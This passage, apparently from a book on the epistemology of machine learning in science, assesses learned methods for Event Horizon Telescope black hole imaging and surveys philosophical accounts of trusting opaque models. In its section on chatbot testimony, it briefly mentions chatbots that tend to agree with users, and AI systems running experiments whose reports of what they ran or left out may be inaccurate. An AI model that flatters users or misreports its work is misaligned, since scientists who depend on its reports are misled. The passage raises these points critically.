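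Matches of this kind need a control. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights produced features that scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models. Some of the apparent structure in a model may therefore come from its input or from the autoencoder. Adebayo's test similarly showed that some heat maps changed little when a model's weights were randomized.

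Changing a feature and watching what happens is stronger evidence. Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette did this with GraphCast in late 2025. They found features that became active for tropical cyclones, sea ice and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. When they adjusted a cyclone feature, the forecast hurricane changed in a physically consistent way, so GraphCast was using that feature.

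This is progress towards a theory of GraphCast, but Abbe's theory let users calculate the finest detail a microscope could resolve. Nobody can yet use the cyclone feature to calculate the strongest storm that GraphCast will forecast correctly. Researchers have found some of the model's parts and know roughly what a few of them do, but they do not know enough about how the parts combine to predict a failure that no test has shown.

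A partial explanation can still tell people what to check. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente described a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments and used this finding to build a simpler test. Fragment length might reflect the disease, but it can also depend on how long a blood sample waits before processing, because blood cells break down and release longer pieces of DNA. Researchers who know that the model relies on length can compare samples from the same patient processed after different delays and see whether the delay alone changes the diagnosis.

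## A worked assessment: machine learning in black hole imaging

Astronomers who study black holes cannot visit or change them, so they depend heavily on checking their instruments. Some have also started using learned models. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a set of radio dishes around the world that observe the same black hole at the same time. Its main targets are M87*, at the centre of the galaxy M87, and Sagittarius A*, at the centre of our own galaxy. The EHT collaboration published the first image of M87* in 2019 and of Sagittarius A* in 2022, both from observations made in April 2017.

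### From radio dishes to a picture

The finest detail a telescope can show depends on the wavelength it observes divided by the telescope's width. The EHT observes at 1.3 millimetres. Dividing that by the Earth's diameter gives an angle of about 21 microarcseconds, where a microarcsecond is one 3.6-billionth of a degree. The ring of light around M87* is about 42 microarcseconds across, so even a dish as wide as the Earth would only just show it.

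Astronomers get close to this sharpness by combining the signals from pairs of distant dishes. Each pair measures how strongly the image contains one pattern of light and dark stripes. Dishes that are farther apart measure finer stripes, and the Earth's rotation changes their spacing and angle during the night. A complete set of these measurements would determine the image exactly. But the 2017 observations of M87* used dishes at only five places, which gives ten pairs of places, so most of the measurements are missing.

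Suppose a picture consists of three patches in a row. One measurement shows that their brightnesses add up to 6, and another shows that the two outer patches are equally bright. The brightnesses could be 1, 4 and 1 (a bright spot), 2, 2 and 2 (an even band), or 3, 0 and 3 (a slice through a ring). All three fit the measurements equally well, but someone who assumes that pictures are smooth will choose the even band.

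Imaging algorithms select among the possible pictures by adding assumptions of this kind, for example that the light comes from a small area. Doboszewski and Elder report that astronomers sometimes count these algorithms as part of the telescope, because the dishes alone do not produce a picture. A phone camera also processes the light it collects before showing a photograph. If the algorithm is part of the telescope, switching to an opaque algorithm makes the telescope itself more opaque.

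The EHT collaboration guarded against bad assumptions by using several algorithms that made different ones. For both black holes, the results strongly favoured a ring. The bright spots along the ring of Sagittarius A* moved when the astronomers changed the algorithm or its settings, so they treated the spots' positions as artefacts.

### Two learned methods

In *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023), Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues used the 2017 data to make a sharper picture of M87*. They worked independently of the EHT collaboration's official analysis, which had not used machine learning. PRIMO learns from simulations of the hot, magnetised gas around a black hole. Its developers chose this approach because, as *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022) explains, the usual assumptions, such as smoothness, may not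 suit black holes, whose brightness changes abruptly in simulations.

The team took more than 30,000 snapshots from the simulations and calculated a set of patterns that reproduce them when added together in the right amounts. PRIMO varies the amounts of 20 of these patterns, along with the picture's size and rotation, to find pictures that match the EHT's measurements. Each pattern contains both coarse and fine detail, so fitting the coarse detail that the dishes measured well also fills in fine detail that they measured poorly or not at all.

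The resulting ring is 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds across. Its width is at most about 23% of its diameter, whereas earlier methods gave an upper limit of about half.

Michael Janssen, an astrophysicist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and his colleagues used neural networks to estimate properties of the black hole and its gas directly from the measurements from pairs of dishes, without making an image first. One of these properties is spin, which runs from 0 for a black hole that does not rotate to 1 for the fastest possible rotation. A negative value means that the gas circles in the opposite direction to the black hole's rotation.

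Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope I*, describe a library of 962,000 simulated observations. For each, they calculated what the dishes would have recorded from a simulated black hole, then added realistic faults, such as atmospheric disturbance and calibration errors. The network for Sagittarius A* has about 135 million weights and learned from 252,000 of these examples, according to *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope II* (2025).

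*Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III* (2025) reports that the trained networks, when applied to the real 2017 data, gave a spin of about 0.8 to 0.9 for Sagittarius A*, with its axis pointing roughly towards the Earth. The Morgridge Institute, which took part in the work, described the spin as "almost top speed" in its announcement, *Throughput computing enables astronomers to use AI to decode iconic black holes*.

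Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on Sagittarius A*, was sympathetic but doubtful. In Live Science's *'Artificial intelligence is not a miracle cure'*, he warned that the poor quality of the data could have biased the result in unexpected ways. The article mistakenly says that the team trained the model on telescope data and produced a new image. The training data were simulated, but Genzel's worry still applies to the real data the team later gave the network.

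Researchers also disagreed about PRIMO. Tiziana Di Matteo, an astrophysicist who uses machine learning, told Scientific American that it was "a beautiful example" of making progress by building physical knowledge into an algorithm. According to Smithsonian Magazine, other researchers worried that its images were sharper but no more accurate.

### How the two methods do on each check

| Check | PRIMO on M87* | Networks on Sagittarius A* |
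|---|---|---|
| Known targets | Passes on simulated black holes | Fail one of two outside tests |
| Other methods | Passes for the ring's diameter; its width is largely untested | Agree on a high spin, disagree about the gas |
| Artefacts | Passes, but the simulations could still affect the width | Pass for faults in the telescope, not for faults in the simulations |
| Access to the workings | Passes | Anyone can run them, but nobody can explain them |
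| Theory of the method | Partial | None |

**Known targets.** Astronomers can't check a picture of a black hole by going there, the way people could go to Delft to check the clock. They test imaging methods on simulated black holes, where they know the right answer. PRIMO reconstructed these accurately, including some whose spin differed from that of the simulations it learned from.

The networks also did well on simulations from the same library that the team had kept out of training, with typical errors of about 10% for Sagittarius A* and 0.3% for M87*. But low errors can mean that a test is too easy. When Janssen and colleagues trained a network on data with random noise but none of the telescope's other faults, its errors dropped sharply, although it would probably have done worse on real data.

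They then tried four cases from a different simulation program, two for each black hole. The networks recovered the main properties in the two cases with spins of 0 and 0.94. For a simulated M87* with a spin of −0.6, the network gave several conflicting answers, so the team could at least tell that something was wrong. For a simulated Sagittarius A* with a spin of −0.1, the network gave −0.9. It also got the state of the magnetic field wrong and put the tilt at 80 degrees when it was 40.

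The training simulations used only five spins: −0.94, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.94. Both tests that went badly used spins between these values, and the estimate of 0.8 to 0.9 for the real Sagittarius A* also falls between them. Two tests are too few to show that the networks generally fail between the training values, but they are a good reason to doubt such a narrow estimate.

PRIMO's estimate of the ring's diameter falls within the range of 39 to 45 microarcseconds that other methods had found. Astronomers can also estimate the diameter almost directly from the data. If the source is a thin ring, the signal from a pair of dishes falls to zero at a separation that depends on the ring's diameter. For M87*, the signal reached zero at a separation of about 3.75 billion wavelengths, or 4,900 kilometres, which implies a diameter of about 42 microarcseconds.

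The width is harder to compare because it depends mostly on pairs of dishes that are even farther apart, and the EHT has few such pairs. Doboszewski and Elder add that PRIMO is not fully independent of the earlier work. Its simulations assume a mass for M87* that comes partly from the 2019 image, which used the same observations. This probably matters little for the diameter, since PRIMO can enlarge or shrink its patterns to fit the data.

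Several other analyses of Sagittarius A* also favour a spin above 0.5, and the EHT collaboration's preferred simulation has a spin of 0.94. But in parts of that simulation's disc, protons can be up to 160 times hotter than electrons, whereas the networks' estimate of this limit is about 14. Another analysis favoured gas that orbits in the opposite direction to the black hole's spin. Much of this work relies on similar simulations, so the estimates of spin may agree because they share errors.

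The team also compared networks. They trained each version three times from different random starting weights, and rejected versions whose estimates from the real data were unstable. This was sensible, but it makes agreement among the remaining networks less impressive, like agreement among thermometers after the maker has thrown out the ones that disagree. The team kept two networks for Sagittarius A* that differed only in how long they had trained. Both gave an axis pointing roughly towards us, but one gave clockwise motion for the gas, as seen from the Earth, and the other anticlockwise. The team preferred clockwise because of observations with other telescopes.

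**Artefacts.** Medeiros and colleagues changed the number of patterns, the assumed total brightness and the night of the observations. The ring's size and width hardly changed, but a faint extension to the south did, so they concluded that the data do not require the extension.

All these pictures still used patterns from the same simulations, which could have made the ring too thin every time. The simulations were also based on theory, so PRIMO would tend to produce a picture that fits the theory. The American Physical Society quoted the astronomer Jessica Lu as saying that this good fit gave her a lot of trust in the picture. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Doboszewski and Elder describe, in which researchers replaced the simulations with random blobs. The algorithm could still reconstruct images of black holes, although it needed more patterns.

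Janssen's team made similar changes to the data for Sagittarius A*. Gas between the black hole and the Earth rotates the polarisation of the radio waves (the direction in which they vibrate). Removing half or all of the constant part of this rotation did not change the estimates, which is reassuring because gas far from the black hole should not affect an estimate of its spin. Adding a rotation that varied over time did change the estimates, so the network evidently uses changes in polarisation to estimate spin and tilt.

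That dependence could be a problem because the network relies on how the gas changes over time, and part of that is known to be wrong in the simulations. In 2022 the EHT collaboration found that most of its simulations of Sagittarius A* varied in brightness more than the real source did. The simulated changes in polarisation may still be realistic, since polarisation and brightness are different properties.

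**Access and theory.** Anyone can look at PRIMO's 20 patterns and see how much each one contributed to the image. Janssen's team published its code and the settings needed to retrain the networks, so other astronomers can repeat the work, but they still cannot explain what the 135 million weights do together. The team plans to develop methods for finding which measurements lead to which estimates.

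Astronomers have a good theory of the dishes and can calculate what each pair would record from any picture. PRIMO's developers have used this theory to work out a limit on the detail their method can recover. Users can rely on this limit, like Abbe's for the microscope, to tell which features not to believe, but nobody has a comparable rule for the networks.

### Doboszewski and Elder's four conditions

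Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method in astronomy. They apply these conditions to PRIMO and two other methods. They mention Janssen's networks only in a footnote, but the conditions fit those networks too.

**The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.** When the EHT collaboration tuned some of its ordinary algorithms, it used discs, crescents and pairs of blobs as well as rings. A model trained on a narrower set can fail on data from outside it. In one study, a model learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it could not do this with galaxies from a different simulation program.

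PRIMO's examples vary widely in appearance, but they all come from one type of simulation. The library for the networks is also large, with two magnetic states and many viewing angles, but it has only five spin values, and the gas always orbits in the plane of the black hole's equator.

**Researchers should track the biases that their choices introduce.** This has gone fairly well for M87*, because a clear group of simulations matches what astronomers observe and PRIMO's developers have tested several of their assumptions. Sagittarius A* is much harder. The EHT collaboration compared its standard simulations with eleven observed facts, such as the size of the source and how much it varies. None matched all eleven, though two matched the nine that don't concern variability. Six simulations with less standard assumptions matched everything at first, but each failed at least one comparison when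 the astronomers ran them longer.

The collaboration could not tell why. The simulations might leave out some physics, one of the eleven facts might be wrong, or the calculations might have been too rough. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the simulations themselves are opaque, because the people who built them cannot say which features make them succeed or fail. The 2022 image does not depend on these simulations, but a model trained on them can reproduce their mistakes.

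Janssen's team found that their networks' estimates were more uncertain for real data than for simulated data, which they attributed to missing physics and gaps in the range of simulations. They also trained a network on non-rotating black holes under a different theory of gravity. Its estimates for the electrons and the tilt were similar, but its output could not have included a spin, whatever the data contained, because a network can output only the properties represented in its training examples.

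**Researchers should test the method where they already have established results.** The EHT can do this when it observes the same two black holes again at the same sharpness, because ordinary algorithms have already produced images to compare with. Researchers can also check PRIMO's picture this way when it is blurred to the telescope's normal resolution, but not its finer detail, which Doboszewski and Elder think nobody should treat as reliable. They can't check a network's estimate of the spin of Sagittarius A* this way either, because no one has an established value.

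**In new territory, the results should agree with those of independent methods.** The collaboration already applies this rule to its ordinary algorithms. PRIMO builds on earlier results from the same data, so it has trouble meeting the rule. The estimate of 0.8 to 0.9 also falls short because much of its supporting evidence depends on similar simulations.

Doboszewski and Elder think the first three conditions are enough in familiar domains, so astronomers there have little need to understand how a model works. They attribute the most serious trouble to the simulations of Sagittarius A*, not to the opacity of machine learning.

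They are mostly right, but missing physics could not have been the main cause of the error in the test with a spin of −0.1, because the right answer there came from a simulation. Janssen's team found that the test case looked more like a training example with a spin of −0.94 than like the closest correct one, and they blamed the gaps between their training examples. They also said that a better-trained network might have told the two cases apart, or at least given a wider range of possible answers. The network therefore added a problem of its own by giving a wrong answer with too little uncertainty.

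### What an opaque method adds if someone has to check it

If astronomers can trust an opaque method only when another method agrees, the obvious reason to use it at all is speed. A trained network can analyse a new observation in seconds. The EHT published images from its 2018 observations in 2024. It has usually observed for about a week a year, but planned upgrades would extend this to about three months and later to the whole year.

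A fast method would save no time if astronomers had to repeat every analysis with the slow one. Doboszewski and Elder suggest that once the two methods have agreed well enough, it may be enough to be able to check individual cases. The time saved depends on how certain astronomers want to be. If they check ten randomly chosen results and find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 26%. They would also need to check any surprising result separately, since a random sample would probably miss it.

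An opaque method is more useful when finding something is hard but confirming it is easy. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Over a year, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails. Researchers trained a model on the volunteers' work and ran it on the full archive, where it flagged 2,487 more possible trails. The researchers checked these and confirmed 1,701. About a third of the model's suggestions failed this check, but they did little harm because people could look at each one. Of the confirmed trails, 670 matched known objects. The other thousand or more came from unidentified objects, and astronomers would probably have missed them without the model.

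Black hole results are not so easy to confirm. Beyond speed, PRIMO adds a more precise width for the ring, and the networks add a narrow estimate of spin. These results also have the weakest independent support. If another method could already confirm them, the learned methods would add little except speed. For now, the learned methods mainly contribute predictions that later observations can test. Doboszewski and Elder allow for this when they say that PRIMO's finest details may be useful as bets on future observations.

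Astronomers may soon be able to test the spin. In 2026 they announced the discovery of S301, a star that orbits Sagittarius A* at up to 25,000 kilometres per second, according to the European Southern Observatory. A spinning black hole drags the space around it, which gradually turns the orbits of nearby stars. *S301 and friends* (2026) calculates that the tilt of S301's orbit could change by up to about 0.055 degrees on each trip around the black hole, some 30 times more than for S2, a star astronomers had already tracked closely.

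This kind of measurement would not depend on simulations of gas, although astronomers would have to separate the effect of spin from the pull of other matter near the black hole. *Discovery of a star sensitive to the spin of Sgr A\** (2026) tests the idea on current observations combined with simulated future ones. Part of the answer may come fairly soon, but measuring both the amount and direction of the spin would take much longer. Scientific American cautions that the forecast assumes a high spin, so success is not certain.

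If S301's orbit implies a spin between 0.8 and 0.9, the networks will have passed a test that used none of their simulations. If the orbit rules out such a high spin, astronomers will know that the estimate was wrong but will still have to work out whether the error came from the simulations, the gaps between the five training spins or the networks themselves.

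## Deciding whether a learned model is an instrument

Some astronomers count an imaging algorithm as part of the telescope, so they might also count the neural networks that estimated the spin of Sagittarius A* as part of it. Whether a model is an instrument matters because people use the instrument analogy to argue that scientists can trust a tested model on the same grounds as a telescope. If a model isn't an instrument, passing the same tests may give scientists less reason to trust it.

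### Mitchell on the norms for instruments

Mitchell thinks scientists should treat machine learning as one more instrument. Chemists trust NMR because they have a theory of how magnetic fields affect atomic nuclei, they get the same results when they repeat an experiment, and other methods agree. It doesn't matter to them that NMR detects things in a way no human could. Mitchell likewise doesn't object to a neural network finding patterns in its own way, and would judge it by the same three standards.

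Computer scientists already accept at least one of these norms, that results should replicate. In 2018 *Science* reported that researchers who wanted to compare a new algorithm with a standard benchmark could not reproduce the benchmark's results. The report described this as a replication crisis, and Mitchell points out that it would hardly be a crisis unless people expected results to replicate.

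Mitchell says she is defending the norms, not any particular model. The norm requiring a theory is the hardest to meet. For a learned model, she looks for this theory in an analysis of the learning rule, such as an explanation of why training on labelled examples suits one type of problem and training by reward suits another.

A learning rule explains how the weights got their values, but not what the finished model does with them. Similarly, a full account of how Galileo ground his lenses would explain the shape of the glass but not the path light takes through it. Copies of a model trained by the same rule on the same examples can behave differently, so someone who knew only the rule could not predict how a particular copy would behave. The rule, the data and the starting values together determine every weight, but anyone with the finished model can already read the weights directly.

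Mitchell's discussion of NMR also suggests a stricter test, that an instrument should not rely on assumptions that favour one of the hypotheses it is used to compare. NMR can decide between two proposed structures for a protein because the theories behind it concern nuclei in general and do not favour either structure. She thinks which assumptions an experiment relies on matters more than how many. Learned models often do badly on this test. AlphaFold 3 learned from structures of the kind it predicts, and PRIMO learned from simulations based on the theory its pictures seem to support.

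Replication and convergence carry over to machine learning, as Mitchell says. But chemists had further reasons to trust NMR, and these are largely missing in machine learning.

### Duede on why neither kind of support is available

Duede accepts that scientists can have good reason to rely on learned models. He asks whether that reason is a familiar one, and considers a track record, the grounds for trusting instruments and the grounds for trusting experts.

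He thinks a track record is not enough, partly because copies with equal test scores can behave differently in use. He adds that many real quantities have "fat tails", meaning extreme values occur far more often than under a bell curve. Under a bell curve, one case in 10,000 lies more than 3.7 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average, and one in a million more than 4.8. A test on 10,000 cases therefore covers most of the range of the next million. But if a quantity's chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*², one case in 10,000 exceeds 100 and one in a million exceeds 1,000. The model will probably eventually be given a case ten times larger than nearly everything in the test.

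This argument is weaker against error rates than Duede suggests. If future cases come from the same source as the test cases, a test's upper bound on the error rate still holds, whatever the shape of the tail. But that bound limits only how often the model is wrong, and with fat tails, a single mistake about an enormous earthquake could matter more than all the model's other mistakes combined.

Duede then divides instruments into two kinds. A physically mediated instrument, such as a thermometer, works because a physical process links it to what it measures. Users need good reason to believe that this process is reliable, but they don't need a theory of it. His examples are the early telescope and litmus, which alchemists used for centuries before anyone had a chemical theory of acids. So he accepts the historical part of the instrument analogy, that scientists could rely on instruments before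 they had a theory of how they worked.

A theoretically mediated instrument, such as a computer simulation, works because it carries out a sound procedure. A person could in principle do the same calculation on paper, so its reliability depends little on the computer. Users of this kind of instrument do need to know its principles. Nobody would believe a program that guessed the position of a swinging pendulum at random, even when it guessed right.

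In Duede's view, a learned model has neither kind of support. It is a mathematical function, and its output does not come from a direct causal connection with the world. People know how the trained network multiplies and adds, but not what principle it applies or where that principle fails.

The claim that calculation breaks the causal link between an object and a model's output is hard to maintain for a model that works on images. Light from a galaxy strikes a sensor, the sensor produces numbers, and a computer turns the numbers into a label. A different galaxy would produce different numbers and perhaps a different label. If arithmetic broke the causal link, a digital thermometer would not be an instrument either, because it calculates temperature from the electrical resistance of a sensor.

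Duede answers that many instruments combine physical and theoretical processes, and that each part needs its own justification. The thermometer's formula has this justification because physicists know how resistance changes with temperature. The camera has one too, but the network that processes its output does not.

That seems right, but it means the missing causal link was never the main problem. The network that predicted beer-drinking from knee X-rays had an unbroken physical chain from the patient to the output, but it probably responded to the X-ray machine. Its makers had no reason to think the output depended on the knee, or that it would depend on the same thing at another hospital. Duede also makes physical instruments sound more dependable than they are when he writes that mercury will always expand at the same rate. Regnault and others had to test each instrument to find out where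 it was consistent.

The causal chain is still useful for testing. An astronomer can put a different object in front of a camera and see whether the output changes, much as the Accademia del Cimento did with its physical model of Saturn. Someone whose learned model works only on a table of old records can change the table, but not the things it describes.

Duede's claims about looking inside models are now partly out of date. He wrote in 2022 that researchers had no good reason to believe that networks contain rules people could understand, and much of his evidence concerned methods like heat maps. Researchers have since found a cyclone feature in GraphCast and changed the forecast by adjusting it, so there is now some reason to expect networks to contain parts that people can name. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can work out a model's limits from its parts, which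 is still true.

He thinks such methods may eventually provide a new kind of justification, because researchers would experiment on the model as they usually experiment on nature. This is less new than he suggests, since Galileo and Regnault also experimented on instruments, Galileo with paper squares and Regnault with different kinds of glass.

### Measurements that contain inferences

Žliobaitė calls learned models measurement instruments, but she thinks they change what a measurement is. The designers of a traditional instrument fix in advance how its readings relate to the quantity of interest, and scientists then work out separately what a reading implies. When a model learns the relationship from examples, part of that reasoning happens before there is a reading, and the training data become part of the measuring procedure.

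Suppose a model estimates the masses of galaxies from photographs. A certain kind of faint smudge could be a small, nearby galaxy with a mass of 1 unit or a large, more distant one with a mass of 11. In the training data, 90% of these smudges were small galaxies. A model trained to minimize squared error will give the average for each smudge, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2, although none of these galaxies has a mass of 2. If an astronomer uses the model on a part of the sky where half the smudges are large galaxies, the average is 6, but the model still gives 2.

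The model's reading depends on how common large galaxies were in the training data, whereas a ruler's reading doesn't depend on how common long objects are. An astronomer who lowered the model's reading because large galaxies are rare would be counting their rarity twice.

According to Žliobaitė, uncertainty about a learned model's data and design helps determine what counts as a measurement, whereas uncertainty ordinarily limits what scientists can conclude from a measurement they already have. In the galaxy example, it isn't obvious whether the 2 is a poor measurement of one galaxy or a good summary of the training data.

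Measurements have always contained inferences. NMR chemists remove noise and known errors from their signals before they work out distances, and the EHT's ordinary algorithms assume that pictures are smooth. But people wrote those assumptions down, and others can change them one at a time. The galaxy model's assumption that 90% of smudges are small came from its training photographs, and a careful team could find and correct for it only if someone thought to count the small smudges in them.

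Žliobaitė says such models blur the boundary between instruments and scientists because they do work that scientists used to do. She does not think the models understand or intend anything. She compares the risk that scientists will defer to a model's scores with the older habit of accepting or rejecting results according to a threshold of statistical significance.

Alvarado (2023), in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, prefers a broader category than instrument: epistemic technology, which people design for gaining knowledge. AI qualifies because people build it for use in inquiry, and it works on data through operations such as prediction and analysis. A telescope is also built for inquiry, but it works by bending light.

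For Alvarado, what a technology is depends largely on what its makers intended it to do. A model that is always wrong would still be an epistemic technology, just as a broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew. Classifying AI this way therefore establishes what to judge it by, but not whether it meets that standard, and he leaves open whether AI deserves this kind of trust. He warns that a good reason to trust one method does not automatically carry over to a new technology derived from it. On this view, astronomers' confidence in a telescope would not by itself justify confidence in a network that analyses its images.

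Alvarado also discusses a similar analogy from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Alvarado replies that a patient may accept an unexplained treatment from a doctor, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects reasons. Aspirin is also easier to check than a diagnosis. Someone who takes it for a headache soon knows whether it worked, while a patient with a wrong diagnosis may not find out for years.

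### Reliability without insight

Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism holds that scientists may rely on an opaque process that is consistently accurate. It does not require deciding what kind of thing a model is. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes three kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable, which are its technical performance, how well its builders have put scientific concepts and theories into it, and how well its results hold up when other people debate, test and try to replicate them.

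This fits the history of the telescope fairly well, since Clavius and his colleagues relied on repeated observation and debate without a theory of how it worked.

Humphreys also judged algorithms by their reliability, but he argued in 2020 that counting errors is not enough. If a face-recognition system identifies 99,999 people correctly and then places an innocent person at a murder scene, its error rate is 0.001%. Humphreys thinks one such mistake can be reason enough to stop treating the system as a source of knowledge. He calls these mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors.

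Durán's example of the problem is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software failed while converting a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

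Durán's reply depends on what caused the error:

- **A random fault.** Users should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error does not return, they were unlucky and can go on trusting the algorithm. If it does return, the fault is probably systematic.
- **A change in conditions.** A system built for uncovered faces will make mistakes about people in masks. Users should suspend their trust in those cases until someone restores the old conditions or improves the system, but they need not abandon it altogether.
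- **The wrong evidence.** In 2016 two researchers reported that a network could recognise criminals from photographs of their faces, with an accuracy that they put at about 95%. No theory of crime connects it with the curve of a mouth, so the score was a bad reason to trust the network. Users have to give up such a reason when a better one is available.
- **Missing evidence.** NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had allowed for this. Durán would let the relevant community debate such cases and overrule the earlier assessment.

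Running an ordinary image classifier again does little to check its answer, because its weights are fixed and it normally gives the same answer, errors included, to the same photograph. The advice about changed conditions is better. After Horky saw stars doubled, a sensible observer could have done something similar by continuing to trust the telescope for ships while doubting it for bright points. But a slight difference between two X-ray machines is much harder to notice than a mask, and without a theory of the model nobody knows which differences matter. The other two replies help only after someone has noticed that the evidence was wrong or incomplete.

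Durán concedes that his conditions probably won't cover every case, and that relying on a community's debates partly returns to human judgement. He also thinks Humphreys asks for more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. The Ariane 5 failure supports him on this, because its software was ordinary code that engineers could read, which shows that rare and serious errors also occur in systems that aren't opaque. But the investigators found the reasoning that had failed and could say which flights it would affect. After a similar failure in a learned model, its makers might have only the one bad case and a guess about which other cases resemble it.

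### Taking a model's word for something

A classifier gives a label and a weather model gives a forecast. A language model gives sentences, and people now use language models to write arguments and to plan and run experiments. Believing a chatbot's answer might be like trusting a thermometer reading, or like believing what a friend says.

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, compares beliefs based on instruments with beliefs based on testimony. For instruments, he follows the philosopher Ernest Sosa in requiring that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some basis for assuming so, such as its past success or another person's recommendation. Philosophers usually require more of testimony. Depending on the account, the speaker must believe what they say, intend the listener to believe it, or take responsibility for it. It is doubtful that a chatbot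 does any of these.

Freiman and Miller's *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020) proposes the term "quasi-testimony" for what machines say or write. The paper lists four differences between these machines and people: machines are not imaginative or playful, they keep to scripts in narrow contexts, they make different kinds of errors, and they have no moral worth. Language models have made the first two out of date. The difference in errors matters most to a listener, because people learn over a lifetime to notice signs that another person is guessing or lying, and a chatbot's mistakes may lack those signs.

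The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded airport announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks passengers can still learn from them because they relay what is known. Somebody at the airline knows when the plane leaves. A language model, unlike these recordings, may give an answer that nobody has ever known or checked, in which case there is no one to take the responsibility that Koskinen thinks science requires.

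Duede rejects the comparison with experts for a similar reason. A physicist may believe a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody has examined the proof. A chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has the evidence. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons for its output, nobody could inspect them.

This was a good argument about networks that produced only a label. A language model can also write out an argument for its answer, and a reader can judge whether that argument is sound even if the model reached the answer in some other way. The reader then has the evidence and does not need to trust the model. But a sound argument is only weak evidence that the model's next answer will be right, and it doesn't help a reader who can't follow it.

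Iizuka considers how much such a reader can gain by filtering out false statements. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's statements are true, and the reader correctly sorts true from false 90% of the time. The reader accepts 90% of the true statements, which is 54% of the total, and 10% of the false ones, which is 4%. About 93% of the statements the reader believes are therefore true (54 out of 58).

The result depends heavily on the user. If false statements sound so plausible that the user accepts 70% of them, then out of every 100 statements the user accepts 54 true ones and 28 false ones. About 66% of the accepted statements are true, which is barely better than the 60% the user would get by believing everything. Iizuka says that nobody yet knows how well people can filter what chatbots write. Filtering is also likely to work worst on the subjects where people most want help, because they know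 too little to tell what is wrong.

People can also interpret a chatbot's statements as they would an instrument's readings. Iizuka points out that someone who sees a clock showing 1:55 and six seconds usually believes only that it is about 1:55. Similarly, a user who knows that a chatbot tends to agree with people can treat its agreement as weak evidence and its disagreement as stronger evidence. Chemists made the same kind of allowance for the false peaks caused by spinning the sample tube in an A-60. Both cases require knowing the faults, and the A-60's were simpler than a chatbot's and stayed the same for years.

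A system that runs experiments requires both kinds of trust. If it operates a spectrometer, chemists can trust the reading as they always have, because it still comes from the spectrometer. But they have to rely on the system's report for how many experiments it ran, which ones it left out, and whether it prepared the samples as described. A complete log from the equipment would let them check much of this. Without one, the remedy is to have someone else repeat the work with their own apparatus, as the Royal Society did with Leeuwenhoek's observations.

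### Answers that people can check without trusting the model

Scientists can sometimes use a model without trusting it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses an old distinction between how scientists come upon an idea and what justifies believing it. He argues that a model's opacity is a problem only when scientists treat its output as a finding. If they use the output to decide what to investigate, the justification for what they conclude comes from outside the model.

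His first example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians had two ways of describing a knot, one geometric and one algebraic, and suspected a connection between them. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict an algebraic number called the signature from a knot's geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. The team then measured how much each property affected the predictions, and three stood out.

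From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, corrected it, and proved that for every knot *K* of a common type, called hyperbolic:

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, *c* is a fixed number, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. Twice the signature can therefore be far from the slope only if the space is very large or very narrow in places. The proof does not use the network, so it would be just as valid if the network had been wrong most of the time.

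Duede's other example is less clear-cut. In 2018 researchers trained a network to predict where an earthquake's aftershocks would occur. It had an AUC of 0.85, while the best existing theory had 0.583. They compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them, all overlooked by geophysicists, accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede argues that a theory using those quantities has to be justified by its own physics and predictions. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using a formula with only two fitted numbers. Their result supports Duede's view that nobody needs the network to justify the theory, but it also suggests that an opaque model can make a problem look harder than it is.

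Scientists do not always have this option. Duede gives protein structure prediction as a case where they treat the output itself as the result.

Proofs are the clearest case of an output that people can check without examining what produced it. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a solution by one of its Claude models to the invariant subspace problem. Antipov (2026) reported the next day in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the five-page solution had passed a machine check.

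The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space that respect addition and scaling. In ordinary space, a rotation moves most points but carries its own axis onto itself. A Hilbert space also has lengths and angles, but it can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator on a Hilbert space that stretches points by no more than some fixed factor carries some smaller part of the space, other than the single point at zero, into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that carries no such part into itself.

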